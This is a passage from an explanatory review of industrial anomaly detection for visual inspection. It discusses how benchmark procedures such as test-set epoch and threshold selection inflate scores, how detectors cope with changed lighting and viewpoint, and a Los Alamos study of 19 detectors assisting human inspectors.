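Larger images help with small defects but can make large ones harder to detect. On VAD, PatchCore's PG2 was 11.8% at 128 by 128 pixels, 16.5% at 256 and 21.0% at 512. The AUROC of RD4AD, a student–teacher detector, rose from 81.8% at 128 to 84.7% at 256, then fell to 69.8% at 512. Baitieva and colleagues attribute such drops to large defects that the pretrained network no longer processes properly. Each of the network's features covers a fixed number of pixels, so it covers less of the part when the image is enlarged.

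### Choosing the epoch or the threshold on the test pictures

A detector's measured AUROC fluctuates during training, partly by chance. Suppose its true value is 97% and measurements vary around it with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The best of 40 independent measurements would average about 99.2%. Neighbouring epochs are not independent, so the real gain is smaller, but choosing the best epoch on the test images still raises the published score.

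Stopping early can also make a detector better. Baitieva and colleagues set aside 10% of VAD's training pictures, both good and defective, and used them to decide when to stop. SimpleNet stopped after 12 epochs on average instead of 160, and its AUROC on the test set rose from 68.4% to 82.5%. RD4AD and CSFlow gained between two and three points. This method doesn't use the test labels, but it needs pictures of defective parts, which a plant may not have when it first installs a detector.

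Thresholds raise the same problem. *The Threshold Paradox* (Cools, Stassin and Mahmoudi, 2026) examines the effect of choosing a threshold using the labels of MVTec AD's test pictures. The University of Mons team chose thresholds using only some of the defective pictures, then applied them to the full test set. With 10% of each category's defective pictures available, the detector missed 30 of 92 defects in leather and 58 of 119 in screws.

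Leaving out whole types of defect could be worse. The tile pictures include two variants of surface damage. The detector caught all 30 of these defects when the team included both variants in choosing the threshold, but missed 28 when both were left out. The detector ranked the pictures in the same order each time, but without these defects the threshold was set too high to catch most of them. A published result whose threshold was chosen using every test defect assumes that every kind of fault the plant will ever have is already known.

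Cools and colleagues then set thresholds from good training pictures alone. Dinomaly, one of the strongest detectors on MVTec AD, still caught almost every defect, but its accuracy fell from 98% to 79%. Since only 27% of the test pictures show good products, this means that it flagged roughly three-quarters of the good pictures. The team's own version of Dinomaly reached 95% accuracy and, by the same calculation, flagged about 13% of the good pictures, although the threshold was meant to flag 2.5%. Some of those alarms may be correct, because the team found visible defects in test pictures labelled as good, including a cracked hazelnut and a zipper with misaligned teeth.

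PatchCore also failed when its threshold was set from training pictures. Its memory bank consists of patches from those same pictures, so they get lower anomaly scores than new pictures of good products. This is simple to fix, although Cools and colleagues call it a fundamental limitation. The conformal rule sets the threshold from good pictures kept out of the bank, which makes the bank smaller.

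The difficulty also arises with data other than photographs. In *Anomaly detection for generic failure monitoring in robotic assembly, screwing and manipulation*, Grambow, Fenner and colleagues (2025) monitored the forces and movements of robot arms. Their detector learned to reconstruct short stretches of normal runs. The threshold for each signal was the largest reconstruction error on normal runs held out from training. In one task, a robot plugged a cable into an electric stove, and the team staged five kinds of failure. F1 here measures how well the detector finds anomalous stretches rather than defective parts.

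| Failure in the cabling task | AUROC (%) | F1, threshold from normal runs (%) | F1, best threshold for that failure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody pushes the arm | 100 | 54 | 99 |
| Plug is rotated | 98 | 72 | 75 |
| Stove is out of position | 78 | 21 | 52 |
| Connector is the wrong size | 98 | 71 | 81 |
| Plug is missing or replaced by another object | 99 | 89 | 100 |

When somebody pushed the arm, the detector ranked the anomalous stretches almost perfectly above the normal ones, but the team needed recordings of the failure to find a threshold that separated them well. For the rotated plug, even the best threshold gave an F1 of 75% despite an AUROC of 98%, which can happen when anomalous stretches are rare. In live use, small differences in the robot's starting position also set off false alarms.

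F1 can also make a poor detector look good. In a polishing task, the AUROC for detecting the wrong grade of sandpaper was 14%, far worse than chance, yet the best threshold gave an F1 of 93%. When 87% of the stretches are anomalous, a detector that flags everything gets the same F1. Grambow and colleagues suspect that F1 gives false alarms too little weight.

### Overfitting to one benchmark, or harder pictures

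Baitieva and colleagues conclude that research on these detectors is biased towards MVTec AD. The fall in SimpleNet's AUROC from 99.5% to 69.7% is not enough on its own to show this, because MVTec AD was not among the nine collections, so the evaluation rules and the images both changed.

Rolih, Fučka and Skočaj (2024) provide part of the missing comparison in *SuperSimpleNet*. They trained SimpleNet on MVTec AD five times with different random seeds, did not crop the images, and counted only the final epoch. SimpleNet's average AUROC was 97.6%, compared with 98.7% for PatchCore in the same table, so PatchCore is ahead even on the original benchmark. The largest drops from the scores Chen and colleagues list were on screws, from 98.7% to 88.7%, and toothbrushes, from 100% to 89.9%.

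The GLASS paper and the re-test both report results on two other collections, MPDD and VisA, so the pictures are the same and only the procedure differs. MPDD shows metal parts, and VisA covers 12 products, including circuit boards and cashews. The figures are AUROC in per cent.

| Detector | MPDD, Chen and colleagues | MPDD, re-test | VisA, Chen and colleagues | VisA, re-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
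| PatchCore | 93.5 | 94.9 | 94.7 | 90.3 |
| SimpleNet | 98.1 | 86.6 | 97.1 | 90.8 |
| GLASS | 99.6 | 90.1 | 98.8 | 94.2 |

On MPDD, the order reverses although the pictures are the same. SimpleNet loses 11.5 points and GLASS 9.5, while PatchCore gains slightly. PatchCore only stores features and has no epochs to choose from, so a ban on picking the best epoch can't hurt it. The ban may not explain GLASS's loss, since both teams trained it for 640 epochs with the same pretrained network. Chen and colleagues cropped the pictures to the centre and used slightly larger ones, which may account for some of the difference. On VisA, PatchCore also loses more than four points, although it involves almost no training.

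Without cropping, PatchCore drops from 98.7% on MVTec AD to 88.0% on VAD, or about 11 points, probably mostly because the product is harder to inspect. SimpleNet drops from 97.6% to 69.7%, or about 28 points, which is about 17 more than PatchCore. Stopping its training early on VAD recovered 14 of those 17 points. SimpleNet's main trouble on VAD therefore seems to be that it trained for too long, and its features may suit the part nearly as well as PatchCore's do. A plant with no defects on file can't use this fix, though, because it can't tell when to stop training.

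GLASS may struggle for a different reason. Chen and colleagues say they focused on structural defects and did not explore logical ones extensively, while VAD has both. The noise and pasted texture that GLASS trains on do not look much like a wire in the wrong place. Results on MVTec LOCO AD could test this explanation, but the re-test's figures for that dataset are doubtful. PatchCore and MMR have identical results on all four measures in the published table, which looks like a copying error. PatchCore's 84.2% there is also far above the 75.6% that Zhang, Xu and Zhou reported.

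On the other seven collections in the main comparison, PatchCore beat SimpleNet six times and GLASS five times. This supports the claim of bias towards MVTec AD better than the VAD result alone. But whether the images came from a factory or a laboratory does not consistently predict which method won. GLASS had the highest AUROC on the pills, which have real defects, while PatchCore beat it on Real-IAD, where people made the defects on purpose. MPDD also counts as a real-world collection, although it may contain only a few defective objects photographed from several sides.

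Some of the rankings also depend on the fixed image size. On eight products from Real-IAD, PatchCore scored 91.4% and SimpleNet 82.6% at 256 by 256 pixels. At 512 by 512, they scored 94.4% and 94.2%. On VAD, the larger size did not help SimpleNet. A fixed size keeps the comparison consistent, but a factory would try several sizes and might then choose a different detector.

VAD is closer to factory conditions than MVTec AD, but testing on it still differs from deployment. It covers one product, half of its test parts are defective, and the detectors score stored images with no new batches or ageing lamps. Pfab and Rothering's solder-joint models also did well on a fixed collection, then missed their targets in later production. PatchCore's PG2 of 16.5% is therefore better read as an estimate of what it might save on this line under steady conditions, with the threshold already set correctly.

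## Changed lighting, viewpoint and background

Valeo's pictures came from one production line under steady conditions, but lamps age, cameras shift and parts arrive at new angles. Some detectors still rank defective parts above good parts photographed under new conditions almost as well as before, while others do little better than guessing. Several remedies help, but each relies on an assumption about which changes are harmless.

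### Engine blades under four conditions

Mechanics inspect aircraft engine blades with an instrument passed through a borehole, so the view and the light depend on where the hole is. *Industrial Anomaly Detection with Domain Shift* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) presents AeBAD, an image dataset designed around this problem.

Its main part, AeBAD-S, shows single blades. The 521 training pictures show good blades at different sizes and angles against black, grey or blue backgrounds. The 1,639 test pictures fall into four groups. One keeps the training conditions, and the others change the background, the lighting or the camera position. Each group has both good and defective blades. The group with changed lighting, for example, has 75 good and 198 defective ones. The defects include burns from hot gas, damage from objects such as sand or birds, missing pieces and tiny grooves at the edge.

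Zhang's team ran four existing detectors on these pictures. When the conditions changed, all four gave undamaged areas higher anomaly scores. PatchCore and RD4AD, a student–teacher detector, marked undamaged metal as defective. DRAEM and the fourth detector, which both train on artificial defects, tended to miss small defects instead.

The two-number bracket example shows how this can happen to PatchCore. Its memory bank held (1,1), (8,2) and (4,5), a good bracket scored 1, a scratched one scored 3, and the threshold was 2. Suppose a change of light adds 2.5 to the first number of every patch. The metal patch (2,1) becomes (4.5,1), which is 3.5 away from the nearest stored vector. The good bracket now scores at least 3.5, which is above the threshold and higher than the scratched bracket's score under the old light.

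### Digital disturbances and real ones

Baitieva and colleagues measured the effect on eight detectors in two ways. First, they digitally altered the test pictures of 12 products, making one or two changes to each picture, chosen at random from three groups: blur or noise, changed colours or shadows, and a small rotation, crop or change of perspective. Then they ran the detectors on AeBAD-S, where the changes are real. The figures are AUROC in per cent.

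| Detector | 12 products, undisturbed | 12 products, disturbed | Blades, training conditions | Blades, changed conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 91.6 | 74.4 | 71.9 | 70.3 |
| MMR | 91.2 | 65.2 | 84.8 | 81.8 |
| RD4AD | 90.7 | 48.6 | 80.7 | 77.0 |
| CSFlow | 87.9 | 59.4 | 63.7 | 56.3 |
| MSFlow | 87.9 | 53.6 | 62.2 | 50.7 |
| GLASS | 86.3 | 55.9 | 72.7 | 55.6 |
| SimpleNet | 80.7 | 56.5 | 60.4 | 52.1 |
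| DRAEM | 77.6 | 52.4 | 59.6 | 54.8 |

The digital disturbances reduced performance much more than the real changes did. RD4AD fell by 42 points to just below chance on the disturbed pictures, but by less than four points on the blades. One likely reason is that the digital changes differed from picture to picture. In the earlier example with five brackets, a failing lamp added 0.5 to every score and the AUROC stayed at 83%. If a shadow instead adds 0.5 only to the good bracket that scored 0.1, that bracket now scores higher than the scratched one at 0.3, and the AUROC drops to 67%.

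On AeBAD-S, the team tested each kind of change separately and averaged the results. Within each group, good and defective blades have undergone the same kind of change, so all their scores can rise without much effect on the ranking. PatchCore's loss of only 1.6 points therefore doesn't show that a threshold set under the old conditions would still work, and the false marks on undamaged metal suggest that it would not.

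PG2 is the share of good parts that pass when 2% of defective ones also pass. Under the digital disturbances, PatchCore's average PG2 fell from 40.9% to 14.2%, so in a batch with 9,900 good parts it would pass about 1,400 automatically instead of 4,050. RD4AD's fell from 44.7% to 2.0%, the level random scores would give. Both results depend on choosing a new threshold with labelled defects from the disturbed pictures.

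Baitieva and colleagues suggest that PatchCore holds up better because it does not use features from the first block of the pretrained network. This can only be part of the explanation, because SimpleNet uses a similar feature extractor and still lost 24 points on the disturbed pictures.

The blades also show that comparing two benchmarks can be misleading. *SPARC* (Han, Chu and colleagues, 2026) cites AUROCs for PatchCore of 99.1% on MVTec AD and 71.0% on AeBAD-S. But PatchCore scored only 71.9% on blades photographed under the training conditions, so about 27 points of the 28-point difference probably have causes other than the changed conditions, such as the varying size and angle of the blades. GLASS fell from a published 99.9% on MVTec AD to 72.7% on blades under the training conditions and 55.6% under changed conditions, so the new conditions account for about 17 points of its 44-point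 drop. These subtractions are rough because the teams used different procedures.

The unchanged blades are also an imperfect control, because the four groups contain different numbers of good and defective blades and one group may be harder than another. A newer detector, NFAD, scores 95.6% on the blades with changed backgrounds and 90.6% on those photographed under the training conditions. The new conditions could therefore affect PatchCore more than its small loss suggests. PatchCore's overall AUROC on AeBAD-S also varies between teams, and Han's team measured only 64.1%.

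### Eight products with hidden labels

MVTec AD 2 provides a cleaner comparison because it shows the same scenes under different lighting. *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* (Heckler-Kram, Neudeck et al., 2025) describes more than 8,000 high-resolution images covering eight inspection tasks, one each for cans, fabric, fruit jelly, rice, sheet metal, vials, wall plugs and walnuts. Some of the products are transparent or overlap, defect-free examples can vary a lot, and some defects are extremely small.

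The training and validation pictures show good products under regular lighting. Researchers can develop their methods on a public test set with labels, but the official test uses two private sets. One has regular lighting. According to MVTec, the other shows the same scenes with lighting chosen at random from four to six conditions per product. Some pictures in this second set still have the regular lighting, so comparing the two sets understates the effect of changing the lighting. Researchers upload their results to a server that holds the labels, which makes it hard to choose an epoch or a threshold using the private test pictures.

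The dataset paper summarises its results with AU-PRO, the area under the per-region overlap curve, which measures how well a detector locates defects. The per-region overlap at a given threshold is the share of each defect's pixels that the detector flags, averaged over all defects. If the detector flags 80 of a scratch's 100 pixels and 2 of a small hole's 10, the overlap is 50%. Pooling all 110 pixels would give about 75%, so AU-PRO gives small defects more weight.

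The program repeats this at many thresholds and plots the average overlap, PRO(f), against f, the share of normal pixels that the detector wrongly flags. It then averages the curve up to a chosen limit L:

AU-PRO = (1/L) × ∫₀ᴸ PRO(f) df

The two common limits on the false positive rate are 0.05 and 0.3. In a picture with a million normal pixels, AU-PRO includes only thresholds that wrongly flag at most 50,000 of them under the stricter limit, or 300,000 under the looser one. Random scores would flag the same share of defective and normal pixels, so their AU-PRO would be half the limit, or 2.5% and 15% respectively.

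The limit can matter more than the choice of detector. INP-Former is a recent detector that takes its examples of normal from the picture it is inspecting. *Reproducing INP-Former* (2026) tests it on the public pictures. In one configuration, its average AU-PRO is 32.1% with a limit of 0.05 and 57.4% with a limit of 0.3. On cans, the figures are 2.3% and 22.1%, so at the strict limit it locates defects no better than random scores would.

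The abstract of the MVTec AD 2 paper reports an average AU-PRO below 60% for every tested method but doesn't give the integration limit. Han and colleagues cite the paper's benchmark for a PatchCore result of 53.8% at a limit of 0.3, compared with 92.7% on MVTec AD. They warn that the gap also reflects different products and defects. Their own run of PatchCore on MVTec AD 2 reached 42.8% at the same limit, so the limit can't explain the 11-point difference between the two MVTec AD 2 results. A PatchCore figure without a stated limit is hard to compare with either.

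MVTec, Intel and the software company Voxel51 used the two private test sets for a public challenge in 2025. Heckler-Kram, Vaidya and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Reality*, ranked the entries by segmentation F1, which is the F1 score calculated over pixels. Unlike AU-PRO, it requires each team to choose a threshold. The table gives F1 in per cent for two of the five valid entries and five older detectors.

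| Detector | Regular lighting | Mixed lighting | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISVL (winner) | 53.8 | 51.4 | 4 |
| SuperAD (fourth) | 47.8 | 43.2 | 10 |
| MSFlow | 21.8 | 9.0 | 59 |
| RD4AD | 18.1 | 16.7 | 8 |
| SimpleNet | 17.7 | 8.7 | 51 |
| EfficientAD | 15.4 | 8.0 | 48 |
| PatchCore | 3.7 | 3.4 | 8 |

MSFlow was the best of the older detectors under regular lighting, but its score fell by more than half under mixed lighting. RD4AD again performed well under a real change, although its score had dropped sharply on the digitally disturbed pictures. A detector that fails under one kind of disturbance may therefore not fail under another, so a plant should test with the changes it expects.

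PatchCore's small relative fall means little because its score was very low to begin with. Its F1 of 3.7% is strangely low given its AU-PRO of 53.8%, perhaps partly because the threshold was badly placed. Storing good patches seems sound, since SuperAD also uses a memory bank, combined with a newer pretrained network. All the valid entries used images of at least 448 by 448 pixels.

Four of the five valid entries build on INP-Former. It compares parts of a picture with normal patches from the same picture, which may help with lighting because those patches are also dim in a dim picture. The winner also divides large pictures into tiles and then cleans up the marked regions. Several other teams trained on artificially altered copies of the good pictures, which exposed their detectors to a wider range of lighting.

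None of the teams reported how long its method takes or how much memory it needs, though both matter on a moving production line. For the 2026 challenge, the VAND4.0 workshop offered about $6,000 for the best trade-off between efficiency and performance, twice the prize for the best performance alone.

### Matching the new pictures to the old ones

The simplest remedy adjusts the features of new pictures until their average and spread match those of the training pictures. If the new light adds 2.5 to the first number of every patch, the program subtracts 2.5 and the false alarms disappear. This assumes that any difference between the two averages is harmless. If every bracket in a batch is tarnished, the adjustment may also remove the tarnish's effect on the scores.

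Han and colleagues object that a fixed correction cannot adapt to changes that differ between pictures. New lighting may also affect the edge of a part differently from its interior. Training a detector to ignore such differences doesn't always work either. FiCo filters out information about the imaging conditions within a detector similar to RD4AD. It scored 75.7% on AeBAD-S, compared with 81.1% for plain RD4AD, in a comparison by Cao, Nghiem and colleagues (2026) in *NFAD*.

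### Removing the directions that lighting affects

Cao and colleagues' detector, NFAD, learns in advance how changed conditions shift the features. It takes a good training picture and makes copies with different brightness, contrast, colour temperature or shading, and others with the background replaced by new colours or noise. Subtracting the original's features from a copy's removes the blade and leaves only the effect of the alteration.

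From many such differences, the program finds the 16 directions in which the lighting changes move the features most, and another 16 for the background. These 32 directions, out of 768, form the matrix V. NFAD is a student–teacher detector, and the difference between the two networks' features is the residual r. The program removes the part of r that lies along the 32 directions:

r′ = r − VVᵀr

Suppose each patch is described by two numbers, and brightness affects only the first. A good patch under new light might have the residual (3,0), which becomes (0,0), while a scratch with the residual (3,2) becomes (0,2). A defect that changed only the first number would vanish, so the method assumes that the simulated changes never matter to the product. That seems risky for products where a slight discolouration is a defect.

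On AeBAD-S, removing these directions raised the AUROC from 86.7% to 90.5%, and a version that finds them by comparing each picture with its altered copies reached 91.0%. Even without the filter, NFAD beat MMR, the best earlier method in the comparison, which scored 84.6%. The gain on MVTec AD, where conditions barely change, was only 0.7 points. NFAD scored lowest, at 86.0%, on changed viewpoints, which its altered copies do not simulate.

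Defects and changed conditions affect many of the same features. On AeBAD-S, 42.0% of the energy (squared length) of the residuals from defective patches lay along the 32 directions, compared with 42.1% for normal patches. Random directions would capture about 4%. The direction that best separates the average defective patch from the average normal one overlapped with the 32 directions even more, at 58.1%. The program therefore can't distinguish a defect from a change of lighting by the direction of a single patch's residual.

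The filter still works because it shrinks both kinds of residual by similar proportions. On AeBAD-S, the contrast between defective and normal patches changed by less than 5%. Losing evidence does more harm when locating defects, so for that task NFAD removes only the directions that tend to vary across a whole picture. It also removes less when the residual is concentrated in a small area, since lighting usually affects the whole picture, unlike a scratch.

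### Recalibrating with eight good parts

Han and colleagues' method, SPARC, uses new pictures instead of simulated changes. Somebody checks between two and eight parts from the new batch, confirms that they are good and photographs them. At each position in the picture, the program computes the average feature vector, μ, and finds the directions in which the calibration pictures differ from one another. Eight pictures give at most seven such directions. The program then corrects each new feature vector f:

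f′ = f − VVᵀ(f − μ)

Here the columns of V are the directions found at that position. Suppose two calibration pictures give (4,1) and (6,1). Their average is (5,1) and they differ only in the first number, so SPARC sets the first number to 5 in every vector at that position. A new good patch (8,1) and an old training patch (2,1) both become (5,1), and the distance between them falls from 6 to 0. A scratch at (8,3) becomes (5,3), which is still 2 away from (5,1). The program also has to correct the stored training features and rebuild the memory bank, but it doesn't retrain any network.

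With eight calibration pictures, PatchCore's AUROC rose from 68.7% to 83.6% on MVTec AD 2 and from 64.1% to 66.3% on AeBAD-S. The seven detectors whose picture scores depend on the corrected features gained an average of 13.8 points on these two collections. Han's team also gave competing corrections the same calibration pictures, and credits the gain to treating each position separately. Defect location improved much less, by 3.5 points of AU-PRO. On two collections without deliberate changes in conditions, the effects were small and mixed. PatchCore, for example, gained 4.0 points on one and lost 0.3 on the other.

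SPARC treats every difference among the verified parts as harmless, including natural variation between good products. If a defect changes the features in the same way, the correction weakens the evidence for it. The method also handles each position separately, so it may suit products that always lie in the same place. This could be why most detectors gained little on the blades, although one, SubspaceAD, gained 14.5 points.

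Dimmer lighting is harder to correct for when it affects all eight calibration pictures equally. It creates no differences between the pictures, so it becomes part of their average. SPARC leaves this shift in place unless it happens to lie along one of the directions that SPARC removes.

### A worn lamp or a bad batch

Baitieva and colleagues remark that most of these detectors could be used to detect drift, meaning a change in imaging conditions. This is plausible, since Zhang's team found that the scores of good areas rose whenever the conditions changed, but Baitieva's team did not test it separately. A test would have to compare good parts before and after a change, and count how often the alarm goes off when nothing has changed. The AUROCs in the drift experiment compare good parts with defective ones, so they don't measure how well the detectors detect drift.

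Some changes might also fail to raise the scores. Blur could make a scratched part look more normal, and the detector would then miss more defects without raising an alarm. A detector that ignores lighting also can't reveal a failing lamp. A plant that uses one of these remedies may therefore need to monitor the uncorrected scores as well.

A drift alarm would still not identify the cause, because a worn lamp, a bad batch and a new product design can all raise the scores. NFAD's separate directions don't solve this problem. For normal patches, they contain 40% of the residual's energy under unchanged conditions and 44% under changed lighting. That is a small difference to base an alarm on, and defects also add energy to the same directions.

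A single scratched part can't cause a run of high scores, but a worn lamp or a batch of tarnished brackets could. A technician could find out which by putting an old bracket, known to be good, back under the camera. If its score has risen, the imaging has changed. If the score is unchanged, the new brackets are different, and somebody has to inspect them to see whether they are defective.

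## Inspecting metal parts at Los Alamos

Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, inspects small reflective parts called Bowties. Researchers from the laboratory and Coastal Carolina University ran 19 anomaly detectors on pictures of these parts. Some detectors did well on one group of trays and badly on another. Removing suspicious pictures from the training data helped some detectors and hurt others. The laboratory is now trying out software in which a detector suggests where to look and an inspector decides.

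### Nineteen detectors on three colour profiles

In *From Benchmark Performance to Tool Deployment*, Szklarzewski, George and colleagues (2026) started with 1,360 pictures from ten trays. Inspectors had accepted 1,241 of them and rejected 119. Some of the defects are microscopic, and scratch-like gouges can blend into the reflections on the metal.

Nine of the trays fall into three colour profiles (CP1, CP2 and CP3), with three trays each. The tenth tray differed from the rest in colour and zoom, so the team left it out of the tests, and inspectors later discarded it.

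The team trained each detector separately on each profile, using about 300 pictures of good parts. They chose its threshold on validation pictures, which included defects, and kept that threshold for the test pictures. They split the pictures in each profile individually rather than by tray, so a detector that did well on the test might still do poorly on a new tray.

The results are in macro F1. For defects, the F1 score is

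F1 = 2 × caught / (2 × caught + missed + false alarms)

The F1 for good parts is calculated with good parts, rather than defective ones, as the positive class. Macro F1 averages the two scores, so both classes have equal weight even though good parts are more common.

On CP1, the normalizing flow CFlow caught 12 of 17 defects and flagged 1 of 38 good parts. Its F1 was 0.800 for defects and 0.925 for good parts, for a macro F1 of 0.863. On CP2, it flagged all 49 test pictures. Its F1 was 0.339 for defects and zero for good parts, so its macro F1 was 0.170, compared with 0.443 for a detector that flagged nothing. Macro F1 doesn't show whether CFlow ranked the pictures badly or just had too low a threshold.

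CP2's test set has only ten defects, so its results are very uncertain. PatchCore caught nine of them, which is consistent with a true detection rate anywhere from about 55% to almost 100%. Colour may also not be the only reason the results differ between profiles, because 13 of the 20 rejected pictures in CP2 show chips, which appear in neither of the other profiles.

No detector had the highest macro F1 in every test. EfficientAD led on CP1 (0.872) and CP2 (0.760) but came eighth on CP3, where PatchCore led with 0.820. Dinomaly led with 0.771 when the team trained and tested on all three profiles together. Even EfficientAD's best result on CP2 included false alarms on 10 of the 39 good parts.

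How the team prepared the images also affected the scores. Converting them to greyscale lowered CFlow's score by 0.440 on CP1 and raised it by 0.558 on CP2. Enlarging them from 256 by 256 pixels to 448 by 448 raised PatchCore's score on all three profiles, most of all on CP2, where it went from 0.500 to 0.771.

### Auditing the pictures of good parts

Detectors that work in very different ways seemed to reach a similar performance limit, so Szklarzewski and colleagues suspected the training pictures were the cause. They ran every detector on the supposedly normal pictures it had trained on and listed each picture that at least six of the 19 flagged as anomalous. The list was meant to show experts which pictures to check first. The team did not treat it as new labels, but they did retrain the detectors without the listed pictures to see the effect. The table gives macro F1 before and after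 retraining for six detectors.

| Detector | CP1 | CP2 | CP3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dinomaly | 0.861 → 0.956 | 0.712 → 0.735 | 0.744 → 0.849 |
| CSFlow | 0.692 → 0.748 | 0.682 → 0.757 | 0.703 → 0.808 |
| EfficientAD | 0.872 → 0.884 | 0.760 → 0.744 | 0.716 → 0.684 |
| PatchCore | 0.817 → 0.798 | 0.500 → 0.764 | 0.820 → 0.723 |
| DRAEM | 0.719 → 0.689 | 0.657 → 0.852 | 0.686 → 0.360 |
| CFlow | 0.863 → 0.852 | 0.170 → 0.531 | 0.721 → 0.309 |

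The full comparison covers ten detectors on three profiles. After the cleaning, scores rose in 17 of the 30 cases and fell in 13, and seven of the ten detectors got worse on CP3. These ten detectors had the highest scores on CP1 after the cleaning, so the comparison probably overstates the benefit of the cleaning on CP1.

PatchCore's gain on CP2 is less impressive when counted in parts. Before the cleaning, it caught 9 of the 10 defects and flagged 23 of the 39 good parts. Its macro F1 after the cleaning was 0.764, which no result on those 49 pictures can give, so the test set probably changed as well. All ten scores for CP2 after the cleaning fit a test set with 10 defects and 33 good parts. On such a set, PatchCore would have caught 6 defects and flagged 3 good parts, giving far fewer false alarms but missing three more defects than before. By the same calculation, CFlow went from flagging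 every part to catching 1 of the 10 defects.

### What agreement between detectors shows

Removing real defects from the training set should help, since Baitieva and colleagues found that most detectors got worse when defective parts slipped in. *Memory-Distilled Selection for Noise-Robust Anomaly Detection* (Safarov, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested a filter called MeDS on MVTec AD, with defective pictures making up 40% of the training set. The filter raised Dinomaly's AUROC from 87.4% to 99.2%. But the researchers had added the defects themselves, so they knew there was something to remove. Szklarzewski and colleagues don't report how many pictures their audit listed or what experts thought of them.

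Six votes are stronger evidence when each detector rarely raises false alarms. If 19 detectors each flagged 5% of good pictures, independently of one another, about one good picture in 4,000 would get six or more votes. If each flagged 20%, about one good picture in six would. On the CP2 test pictures, EfficientAD flagged 26% of the good parts, PatchCore 59% and CFlow 100%. A vote from a detector that flags everything is no evidence, though the rates in the audit may have been lower because detectors usually give lower scores to pictures they have trained on.

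The detectors also don't make their mistakes independently, because they learn from the same pictures and many use networks trained on everyday photographs. In *TailedCore*, Jung, Park and colleagues (2025) studied training sets in which some products were rare and others included defects. A filter meant to discard damaged patches also discarded most patches from the rare products, because both kinds were uncommon. At Los Alamos, a good part with an unusual reflection could get six votes for the same reason. According to *Isolating to Harness* (2025), the detector would then probably have fewer examples of normal and raise more false alarms on good parts. This might explain the losses on CP3, but nobody has tested it.

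Detectors can also be wrong when they agree that a picture is normal. They may give a scratched part low anomaly scores if an inspector accepted the part and they trained on its picture.

Inspectors' error rates offer a rough check on the audit. In *Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts*, Judi See of Sandia National Laboratories reports an experiment in which 82 inspectors from the US nuclear weapons complex rejected 85% of the defective parts and 35% of the acceptable ones. The Bowtie inspectors rejected only 9% of all pictures, so they must have rejected a much smaller share of good parts. If they missed 15% of defects, as See's inspectors did, and all their rejections were correct, about 21 of the 1,241 accepted pictures (less than 2%) would show a defect. The apparent drop from 39 to 33 good test pictures suggests that the cleaning removed about 15% of CP2's good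 pictures, and most of those parts were probably fine.

Language models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models on questions that both got wrong. On one leaderboard, every pair chose the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%.

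Agreement between detectors is therefore a better reason to check a picture than to delete it. Safarov and colleagues also tested this use by ranking training pictures so that a reviewer would see the most suspicious first. When MeDS ranked the pictures, the reviewer could find every defective one after checking a smaller share of the training set than when they were ranked by Dinomaly's own scores.

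### The inspector makes the decision

Inspectors used to look at each picture in a separate viewer and type their observations and decision into a spreadsheet. The new software shows a heat map of suspicious areas, and a program for outlining objects turns those areas into proposed regions. The inspector accepts, rejects or redraws each region, then separately confirms whether to accept the part. The software stores the outlines, the decision and the review history, and the laboratory plans to use finished inspections to retrain the detectors. New inspectors could also compare their decisions with cases that experts have reviewed.

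Inspectors had only begun testing the software when Szklarzewski and colleagues wrote their paper. The team had not yet measured how the software affected inspection time, consistency between inspectors or the training of new inspectors.

Experiments elsewhere suggest that heat maps can help a lot. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, had workers at a Siemens factory each inspect 200 pictures of electronic products. All the workers saw a quality score from an AI system, and a randomly chosen group also saw a heat map. Workers with the heat map caught 93.0% of the defects, compared with 82.0% for the others, and took about the same time. They also overruled 96.9% of the system's mistakes, compared with 86.4%. The AI system alone caught 92.9% of the defects, more than the workers who saw only its score.

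A misplaced highlight can increase inspection errors. In *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*, Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld (2023) asked volunteers to find faulty bars in pictures of chocolate moulds. In their second experiment, correct highlights reduced errors from 32.7% to 1.9%. When the highlight marked a sound bar and the fault was elsewhere, errors rose from 29.3% to 54.1%. Eye tracking in the first experiment showed that people spent less time searching the rest of the mould when a highlight was misplaced. A heat map that reacts to a reflection on a Bowtie could similarly distract an inspector from a real defect.

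*AI-Driven Collaborative Assembly Line Inspection* (Ünal, Okasha and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot-mounted camera at a kitchen-appliance factory in Turkey that checks cooker hoods and marks possible defects for an operator. Working time per hood fell from 82 to 61 seconds, and operators looked at the product 82% less often, which saves effort but gives them fewer chances to notice a defect the camera missed. The detector was about 85% accurate, and most of its errors were false alarms on white hoods, where it mistook lit button icons for defects. Reflections caused trouble at this factory too, and the team had to rearrange the lights and fit a polarising lens.

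### Keeping the definition of normal up to date

At Los Alamos, a normal part is one that an inspector has accepted. *Abstract Summarizing Bowtie Dataset* (Jones and DeBardeleben, 2025) describes a spreadsheet for each tray with the decision, the type of defect and an anonymous number for the inspector. *Abstract Summarizing Bowtie Data (Round 3)* (Jones, Chakrabarti and DeBardeleben, 2026) reports that the inspection notes for newer trays have separate entries for a close-up and a wider view of each part. A defect may be visible in only one view, so a picture of a defective part can look normal.

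Inspectors' standards can also vary. See's *Visual Inspection Reliability Study* (2014) summarises decades of inspection research, which found that no defect is detected by every inspector and that detection varies over time. In her later experiment, sending parts to another inspector when the first was unsure was not an effective way to improve accuracy. This approach does not catch mistakes the first inspector makes with confidence.

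Retraining can make such mistakes permanent. Suppose an inspector accepts a scratched part because the heat map shows nothing unusual, and the picture is added to the training set. The next detector will be less likely to highlight similar scratches, so later inspectors will be less likely to look for them. Szklarzewski and colleagues recommend auditing the normal pictures whenever a model is approved for use, rather than cleaning them once. The laboratory also makes many specialised parts whose requirements change, so somebody has to decide whether parts accepted under the old requirements still count as normal.

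## Alarms and shutdowns: EDF and Milford Haven

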